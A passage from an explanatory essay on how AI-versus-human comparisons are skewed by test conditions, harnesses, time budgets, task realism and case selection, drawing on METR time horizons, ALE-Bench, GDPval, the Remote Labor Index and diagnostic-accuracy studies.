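Microsoft explained the ban by saying that the journal's cases are online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. Some search engines also display AI-generated summaries, so the study could have partly measured the performance of another AI system. King and Nori wrote that the restrictions were meant "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

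The worry about searching justifies keeping physicians away from the published cases, but not denying them a printed textbook, offline treatment guidelines or a colleague who had not read the case. The programming benchmark ALE-Bench has a partial ban, which lets AI systems search the web for general concepts but not open pages that mention the contest by name. Measuring raw performance is legitimate, but then the natural opponent is o3 alone, and the announcement should state that the physicians were cut off from their usual resources.

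Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their physician results a first approximation. But *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) repeats the claim of four times the accuracy of doctors in its headline, and mentions only near the end that the doctors worked without textbooks or colleagues.

### More hours, different winners

Time limits can change whether humans or AI score higher. In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

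All three results are correct, and a press release could have cited any of them. The agents wrote and tested programs more than ten times as fast as people did, so they had a decent solution before an expert had fully understood the task. The agents then improved slowly, while the experts kept finding better ideas. The 32-hour result is the best of several separate attempts rather than a single 32-hour attempt, so it partly reflects the advantage of having four experts instead of one.

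These agents used models from 2024, and the experts' advantage on longer time budgets has since shrunk or disappeared. In TasteVal, for example, which gave humans and AI equal processor time, Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts.

Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), in *ALE-Bench*, found a similar pattern in programming contests. Their benchmark consists of 40 past problems from the Japanese contest organiser AtCoder, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody knows the best possible solution. Contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two. The table gives average performance on AtCoder's scale, which runs from 0 to about 3,500 and depends on a contestant's rank:

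| System | Short contests | Long contests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,293 | 1,114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,389 | 1,301 |
| o4-mini (high setting) | 1,677 | 1,307 |
| ALE-Agent (10 problems only) | 2,285 | 1,474 |
| Average human contestant | 1,252 | 1,257 |

Imajuku and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of programs an AI can try. In four hours, o4-mini wrote more than 100 programs per problem, and ALE-Agent, a harness built for these contests, produced about 1,000. A person can try only a few approaches in that time. Given two weeks, people find more sophisticated solutions that are harder for an AI to match by trying many variants.

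This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The AI systems had only four hours on every problem, including those on which people had spent 200 hours or more. They may therefore have ranked lower in the long contests because they are worse at sustained work, or just because their opponents had at least fifty times as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the special harness was also an exception to the pattern, doing slightly better on the long problems in the ten-problem subset.

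Later contests gave people and AI systems the same time limit. In December 2025, ALE-Agent beat 804 human participants in a four-hour contest, at a cost of about $1,300 according to its developer, Sakana AI. The contests' organiser remarked that it had tended to do well in short ones. Earlier that year, an OpenAI system came second in the ten-hour world final. In 2026, AtCoder extended the final to two days and barred submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. (*World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026).

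Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won easily, even though people had more time and the organisers had picked a problem that they expected to favour humans. Przemysław Dębiak, the 2025 champion, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. Experts may still overtake AI on such problems if they have long enough, but they would now need more than two days.

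### Where METR's human times come from

METR has developed a measure of AI progress based on how long tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human completion time of tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, so the horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, although it is often misread that way.

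The method has three steps. METR first times people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, compared with 70 for the ordinary average. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

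p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model has a 50% chance when *t* equals *h*. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

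A model's horizon therefore depends directly on how long people took to do the tasks. If every task had taken people twice as long, every model's horizon would double without any change in the models.

Kwa and colleagues used about 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take people less than a minute, such as spotting which of four files is a script. Another 97 are software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and the other seven come from RE-Bench, which METR counts as eight hours each. The human times came from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

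METR had measured times for 148 of 169 tasks and used its researchers' estimates for the other 21. Excluding the very short tasks leaves about 80 with measured times and 286 successful attempts between them, or three or four per task. Measurements now matter most for the longer tasks, but in a January post on the limits of the method, a METR researcher passes on a colleague's observation that most of these tasks have no human times at all (METR, 2026). The suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, but *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) still describes their lengths as either measured or estimated.

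Models have meanwhile reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. In May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### Objections to the human times

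Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR overestimates how long people need for its tasks, which makes the AI models it tests look more capable than they are. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the people it timed had little or no experience with the tasks. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

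His best evidence comes from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. On work like this, a time horizon of five hours based on contractors' times would be between 17 minutes and an hour if based on maintainers' times.

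The correction for METR's main tasks should be smaller, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. Either measure of human time can be right, depending on who would otherwise do the work. Kwa and colleagues say they mean a knowledgeable person who is new to the task, but people usually leave this out when they quote a horizon in hours of "human" work.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more, and gave the speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Under the terms he quotes, the incentive to work slowly is less clear than he suggests. The bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. If that average was four hours, someone on $75 an hour would lose $75 by finishing an hour early but gain $300 if this made her the fastest. Hurrying would increase her expected pay if it raised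 her chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, which is quite possible against two or three others.

Another problem makes the times too short. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, people could drop a task if they were stuck, METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, and only successful attempts counted towards the time. If two people finish in four and six hours and three others give up after eight, the task is listed as 4.9 hours long, although three of the five needed more than eight. Nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks were unsuccessful. METR replies that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but agrees that counting failures as "longer than this" would raise the measured lengths. The models' horizons would then go up.

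The errors therefore go in both directions, and nobody knows which is larger. METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This rate does not change if all human times are too long by the same factor. METR also found that adding random errors to the human times made little difference, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

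This works for errors that affect all tasks alike, but Witkin doubts that these errors do. A specialist may need only a fraction of the listed time for a long task, but can do little to speed up a one-minute task. Suppose the horizon rises from 1 to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the right person could really do the 16-hour tasks in four hours, there were only two doublings, or one every eight months. METR's researcher concedes a similar point, that because most long tasks lack measured times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run trend is therefore fairly secure, but the recent acceleration is less certain.

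Incentives matter even more if people's failures count as well as their times. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's success rate at each task length with that of METR's human participants, instead of with a fixed 50%. The horizon would then be the task length at which the human success rate overtakes the model's. METR puts little weight on the human success rates because people had too little incentive to finish long tasks.

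By this measure Claude Opus 4.5 had practically caught up with humans, which produced the absurd estimate in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, the same calculation with the same model results gives 35.9 minutes. The projected date for reaching human level moved much less, from early to late 2026, but a horizon that depends this heavily on an assumption about human performance is not a usable measurement.

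### The harness on the AI side

Test conditions matter just as much for AI systems' scores. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The context is the text a model can take into account at one time. It fills up in a long game, so the harness has to shorten or discard some of it.

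In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation uses 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. That is right for a ranking, because otherwise a company could move up by writing better software around the same model. It is less clearly right for a comparison with people. A person playing a long game remembers what she has tried, and a harness that loses track of this may handicap the model, much as a radiologist is handicapped by reading an image without the patient's history. If customers get the same features, 99.9% is closer to what they can expect on such games. Either figure is acceptable in a claim about human-level performance if the harness is named with it.

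The results from ALE-Bench show how far a harness can move one model up or down a human ranking. Imajuku and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten problems, with a limit of four hours each time:

| Harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average performance | Position among human contestants | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands, a general-purpose harness | 903 | top 83% | $3.25 |
| Repeated refinement of one solution | 1,198 | top 54% | $11.10 |
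| ALE-Agent | 1,879 | top 7% | $100.33 |

The model ranked below most contestants with OpenHands and among the best with ALE-Agent. ALE-Agent added expert advice on standard techniques and a search through many candidate programs, so some of the gain came from human knowledge and some from spending thirty times as much.

The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final was a seven-hour contest with exact solutions. An OpenAI researcher described the winning system as a model with a small harness to increase the computing power it used during the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) notes that the system had no internet access. This rules out looking up answers but does not fix how much computing power the system could use, which can decide the ranking in these contests.

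### What it means to match conditions

Researchers can match conditions in at least three ways, and each answers a different question.

One approach is to give both sides the same information, which shows who draws better conclusions from it. The image-only studies did this, and Microsoft's gatekeeper came close, since both sides could get the same facts about the patient. Equal access to medical knowledge is harder to arrange. Researchers can't remove textbooks from a model's training, so they can only let the humans use textbooks too.

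Giving humans and AI equal budgets shows which achieves more with the same resources, but the answer depends on the resource. A four-hour limit favours an AI system that can write a thousand programs in parallel. An equal spending limit can favour either side. ALE-Agent's winning run cost about $325 an hour, more than many programmers earn. In Microsoft's study, however, the o3 model cost about 15 cents per case, while a physician paid $120 an hour costs about $24 for 11.8 minutes. An equal budget would therefore have paid for more than 150 AI attempts at each case. Wijk and colleagues handled this well in RE-Bench by reporting results for several budgets, which lets readers see at which budgets humans or AI led.

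The remaining option is to let each side work as it normally would. The physician can consult the patient's records, reference works and a specialist, and the AI system has the harness and spending limit it would have in use. A hospital needs this comparison before it buys a system. But its results are the hardest to interpret, because a difference could come from the people, the model or anything around them, and a scientist would learn little from it about how well a model reasons.

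Normal conditions also change. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that physicians are free to consult language models in practice, and many now do. For a hospital where they do, the relevant alternative to MAI-DxO is a physician who can consult o3 or its successors about the same case, but the rules of Microsoft's study did not allow this.

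## Whether the test resembles the job

Even under fair conditions, a test that covers only a small part of a job can't show that an AI does the whole job as well as a person. In the imaging studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the task was usually to decide whether one image showed one condition. A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for a pneumothorax may also notice a broken rib, a misplaced feeding tube or a shadow that could be cancer. She compares the image with last year's, reads why the ward asked for it, and decides whether to recommend a CT scan, phone the ward at once or do nothing.

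A study can show that a classifier detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) as accurately as radiologists do. Concluding that it is as good as a radiologist requires assuming that whoever does well at this task also does well at the rest of the job. For people, that assumption is often reasonable. Someone who can reliably find a faint pneumothorax has almost certainly spent years in training and learned the rest of the job too, which is why a professional exam needs to cover only a small part of the job. A classifier trained only on pneumothorax has learned nothing else, so it would miss any cancer. Frontier AI systems have much broader skills, but their strengths and weaknesses aren't correlated in the way people's are, so the assumption needs to be checked for each job.

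An AI system can trail clinicians by more on treatment decisions than on diagnosis. In one of the two published randomised trials that Nagendran and colleagues found, 350 children at Chinese eye clinics had a cataract assessment with or without an AI system. The system's diagnoses were 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants, a gap of 12 percentage points. Its recommendations of surgery or follow-up were 71% accurate, compared with 97%, a gap of 26 points. A test of diagnosis alone would not have measured this larger gap.

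### Why a larger area under the curve may not help patients

Medical researchers call a measurement a surrogate if they use it in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker to obtain. The area under the ROC curve is a distant surrogate for benefit to patients. A larger area helps patients only if the classifier is better at the threshold the hospital uses and finds cases that the doctors would have missed. The doctors then have to believe the alert and act on it, and the treatment has to do more good than harm.

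Suppose a new classifier finds six more collapsed lungs in every hundred than the old one. Four of the six are so small that they would have healed by themselves, and the radiologist would have spotted one of the others anyway, so only one of the six patients can benefit. If a doctor puts a chest drain into one of the four who did not need it, that patient risks infection for no benefit. The new classifier has a larger area under the curve, but using it could leave patients slightly worse off. Nagendran and colleagues therefore want randomised trials of usefulness to follow studies of accuracy.

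### Untested hours and dependent steps

Suppose the tasks in a test take up 40% of the hours in a job, and an AI system can do 90% of that work. The test doesn't measure the other 60%, so the system could do anywhere from 36% to 96% of the whole job, depending on how much of the untested work it can do. If it did only the tested tasks, but did them perfectly and instantly, the worker would still need 60% of her hours for the rest, so she could do at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much work.

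A high score on separate tasks can also mislead when the job joins them together. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the system gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting the whole job right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A system that looks excellent at every step would therefore fail two jobs in five. To complete 95% of the jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

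The result depends heavily on both conditions. If a supervisor fixed half of the errors, the success rate would rise to 78%. If the errors all fell in the same few difficult jobs instead of occurring independently, the rate could be as high as 95%.

METR's software tasks seem to follow a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the length of the task, as it would if a system had the same small chance of going irreparably wrong in every minute of work. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon lower, at about a quarter of the 50% one. The extrapolation to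 99% is very uncertain, but an employer who needs that level of reliability cannot rely on the 50% horizon.

### GDPval

OpenAI developed GDPval to measure AI on tasks closer to real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work. In one example, from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

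The request contains all the context, so the AI system never has to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. To see how much the context mattered, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. The instructions employees receive are often closer to the shortened requests.

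To grade the work, an expert in the occupation looks at the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, which takes more than an hour per comparison on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They may sometimes have recognised an AI system by its style, and Grok's deliverables occasionally mentioned Grok by name. In the first results, on a public subset of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

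Doing the task is still only part of the work, because someone has to check the result. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes for a task in the public subset, and GPT-5 needed about four and a half. Checking its deliverable took an expert 109 minutes. Suppose she does the task herself whenever GPT-5's version isn't better than a professional's, which was 61% of the time. The average time per task is then

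4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, but on this estimate it would make the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. Newer models with higher win rates would save more. The estimate omits the time spent checking human work, but it also omits the harm from serious mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losses, and those experts classed about 3% as catastrophic, a category that included recommending fraud and giving a dangerously wrong diagnosis. The win rate counts these failures the same as losses caused by minor flaws.

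### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used 240 complete projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The projects came mainly from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and each includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The projects took professionals 29 hours on average, although half took less than 12, and the average price was $633.

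Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether it was at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed scoring checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, so agreement this high could arise by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

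The best system in the first results, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder reported 16.1%.) Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
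| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had done for clients |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

### Why the two scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Different models held the top scores on the two benchmarks in February 2026, but that explains almost none of the gap between those scores.

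The most important difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the kind of output. GDPval's tasks mostly call for text and office files, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards multimedia, because Mazeika and colleagues needed work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. Models are generally weaker at multimedia, and much professional design software does not run on the Linux computers used in the test. The few early successes were mainly report writing, data visualisation and simpler jobs with sound and images, such as making effects for a retro video game.

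A freelance project also tends to have many parts, and the client needs all of them. Among the early AI deliverables, 36% were incomplete, 18% included corrupted files and 15% had parts that did not match, such as a house that looked different between views. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. As in the ten-step calculation, one bad fault can ruin the project even if the rest is good. In a later project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic images of it. The images looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made them with an image generator, and the 3D model they should have been rendered from was so crude and untextured that a client who opened it would not have paid.

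The difference in average project length, 7 hours on GDPval and 29 on the Remote Labor Index, can't explain much of the gap between their results. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones.

The scoring rules are also similar, since both tests count a success when the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Remote Labor Index is somewhat stricter because the work must also be good enough for a client to accept, whereas on GDPval a mediocre report can win if the human one is worse.

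Brand and Burnham criticise the early Remote Labor Index tests for giving models only an hour per project and too little software. The Center for AI Safety has since allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional programs and added a second AI agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would. Some of the rise in scores from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from better test conditions, not better models. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with more time and software, so test conditions do not explain most of the gap with GDPval.

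Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes to the gap. Both tests supply everything the AI system needs, so context is not one of the causes. Neither test includes projects that require questioning the client or working in a team. A model could score 100% on both and still be poor at finding out what a client wants, which is a large part of the job for many professionals.

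### Code that passes and papers that fail

A programming test can use real bug reports and still set a lower standard than the job does. Automated tests check whether a repaired program behaves correctly, but the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to modify later. METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. This can happen even when there is nothing wrong with the automated tests.

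In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge entire research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

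The agents did all the engineering, except that the team had to fix one bug in the harness. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

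The agents would have scored close to full marks on a test of engineering alone, but their main weakness was judgement. One had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours but settled on one after five hours. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, dropped each after small experiments, and then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but they added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

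Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness showed most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that a single model or harness caused them.

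A bigger limitation for comparing AI with people is that the study had no human baseline. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and nobody gave other researchers the same questions and six days. The study shows that the agents fell short of a leading conference's standard, but not that people would have done better under the same conditions.

This result does not necessarily contradict Opus 5.5's lead over the experts in TasteVal. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and each TasteVal task also had a score to improve, so the researcher could tell whether an idea had helped. Opus 4.8 had to decide what would count as a good answer, as researchers usually do.

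### AI agents among data-science teams

Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, compared AI agents with the entrants in an open competition. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 teams totalling 80 people worked on 17 problems, such as detecting fraudulent insurance claims, from six industries. Luo and colleagues later ran three AI agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on the same problems. MorphMind would have come 9th, Claude Code 10th and Julius AI 11th.

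Luo and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with industry-specific reasoning and that human expertise remains essential. The ranking is only weak evidence for this. The teams could use any AI tools they liked, so the agents competed against people with AI assistance, and no separate group of people worked without it. The agents also had only ten minutes per problem.

The scoring, on the other hand, favoured the agents. A team's score on a problem depended on its rank among those who submitted a solution, and a team that skipped the problem got zero. A team that came first on every problem in two industries and skipped the other four would have scored 2/6, or 0.33, and finished behind all three agents, which scored between 0.38 and 0.51. The median team scored 0.156, so many teams probably skipped a lot of problems. The ranking of ninth out of 29 is therefore partly due to the agents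 attempting every problem.

The problems also required more specialist insight than typical data-science work might. Luo and colleagues generated artificial data, put some of the important information into images and other files, and checked that standard methods did badly if they used only the main table. This is a good test of whether an agent can use industry knowledge, but it can't measure how often data scientists need that knowledge.

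### What narrow tests are good for

Realistic tests take a lot of expert time. For the first GDPval results, experts made nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour, so evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of review from people who knew the exact research question, and could study only two papers. An automatic test takes little work to repeat and applies the same standard every time, so researchers can run it on every new model and use enough tasks to detect a small improvement. Kirgis and colleagues accept this and regard such tests as a complement to their own.

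A narrow test can also refute a broad claim. A classifier that misses half of the collapsed lungs that radiologists find cannot replace a radiologist, however well it detects broken ribs.

Some narrow tasks are also separate tasks in practice. During a colonoscopy, a detection system can sound an alert when it finds a polyp on the video, while the doctor does everything else. Similarly, a hospital might use a pneumothorax classifier only to move suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every image, so the classifier does not have to detect other problems, such as a broken rib. Labelling one image for one condition is then very close to the real job, and a claim limited to that job needs no assumption about the rest of radiology. The hospital should still check that radiologists don't start to read unflagged X-rays less carefully, because they may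 then miss broken ribs they would otherwise have found.

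## How test cases are selected

If a test set contains mostly large, obvious collapsed lungs, the classifier's and radiologists' scores will not apply to a hospital where many collapses are small. This can happen even if the team has recruited the right people, tested them under fair conditions and chosen a realistic task.

### Mild, severe and confusing cases

A test's performance can vary between settings or groups of people, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

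The effect arises because most diseases come in degrees, whereas a diagnosis is usually yes or no. Suppose diabetes is defined as a fasting blood sugar of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. A slightly inaccurate meter will misclassify many people whose true value is 6.9 or 7.1, but hardly anyone at 5 or 12. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many people are close to the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had a disease. When people's values formed a single bell curve, with many near the threshold, the test's sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%.

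*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity depends mainly on how severe the disease is in the people who have it, and specificity on what other conditions are present in the people who don't. For example, a skin fold on a chest X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. A test set containing only collapsed lungs and perfectly healthy chests leaves out such lookalikes, so it will overstate a classifier's specificity.

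The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included women with symptoms. (This is presumably a ratio of odds, since a percentage could hardly rise that much.) But Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which only about one in three found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was.

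They also give a hypothetical example of what the effect means for a general practitioner considering a new test for bacterial infections. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the practitioner's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time using the first study's figures, but only 50% using the second's.

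### Far more disease than in practice

Test sets also tend to contain too many cases with the disease, which researchers call enrichment. Nagendran and colleagues found 62 studies with a yes-or-no outcome, and in the median test set 44% of the cases had the condition. In screening, the share is often 1% or less.

The probability that a positive result is right, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on this share. If *p* is the share of people with the disease, then

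positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, 10,000 images would give these results:

| Share with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44% | 3,960 | 560 | 88% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but at 1% prevalence healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than correct ones. A hospital that expected nine in ten alarms to be correct would find that only one in twelve was.

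Researchers have a good reason to enrich test sets. The median test set in the review had 337 cases. If 1% of them had the disease, that would be only three or four cases, too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. Enrichment is harmless if the added cases resemble those seen in practice and researchers recalculate the predictive value for the setting where doctors will use the system.

A test set with more disease than clinicians usually see can distort the human baseline, because people adjust to what they expect to see. For example, a radiologist might see a faint line at the edge of a lung and clear the image because a pneumothorax is rare among her patients. In a test set where 44% of patients have one, the same line means the probability of a pneumothorax is about 80%. If she notices how much disease the test contains, she will flag more images than she would at work, which raises her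 sensitivity and lowers her specificity. A classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust in this way.

### How the mix of cases can reverse a ranking

It might seem that the mix of cases can't favour either side, since the AI system and the experts see the same ones. But they may find different cases difficult. Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of typical cases and 60% of atypical ones, while experts are right on 90% and 80%. If a share *a* of the test set is atypical, the AI system's accuracy is 95 − 35*a* and the experts' is 90 − 10*a*:

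| Atypical cases | AI system | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 91.5% | 89% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 40% | 81% | 86% |

The AI system leads if fewer than 20% of the cases are atypical and trails if more are. A team could therefore get either result with the same AI system and the same experts, without meaning to mislead anyone. It might exclude blurred images, patients who have had surgery, and cases on which the reference panel disagreed. Each exclusion sounds reasonable, but together they could reduce the atypical share from 40% to 10%.

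Readers can detect this only if the paper accounts for the excluded cases. Just 25 of the 81 studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed had a flowchart showing how patients or data moved through the study.

### Data from another hospital

External validation is a partial remedy, because a team has less control over cases from elsewhere. Of the 81 studies, 35 validated their system on a separate dataset. The data came from another region in 19 of these, from another period in 11, and from both in five. So only 24 studies (30%) used data from another region. Most of the others split a single dataset into development and test sets.

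Data from a later year at the same hospital are a weaker check than data from another region, because the scanner, referral habits and local population may not have changed. A second hospital is only one more sample, and if it is also a large teaching hospital, it may have the same unusual mix of patients. Nagendran and colleagues also want to know whether a system handles normal variations in anatomy and gives the same answer whichever camera took the picture.

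The childhood cataract system was much less accurate in the randomised trial in Chinese eye clinics than in an earlier, non-randomised test. The accuracy of its diagnoses fell from 98% to 87%, and that of its treatment recommendations from 93% to 71%. The share of wrong diagnoses therefore rose from 2% to 13%, so a hospital that relied on the earlier figures would have expected far fewer errors than occurred in the trial. The patients may not be the only reason for the drop, since other conditions could also have differed between the two tests.

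### Questions that AI models failed

Developers of AI benchmarks usually choose their questions deliberately, and their selection rules can favour people or AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Short-answer questions qualified only if every model got them wrong. Multiple-choice questions could still qualify if one model got them right, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers then narrowed these down.

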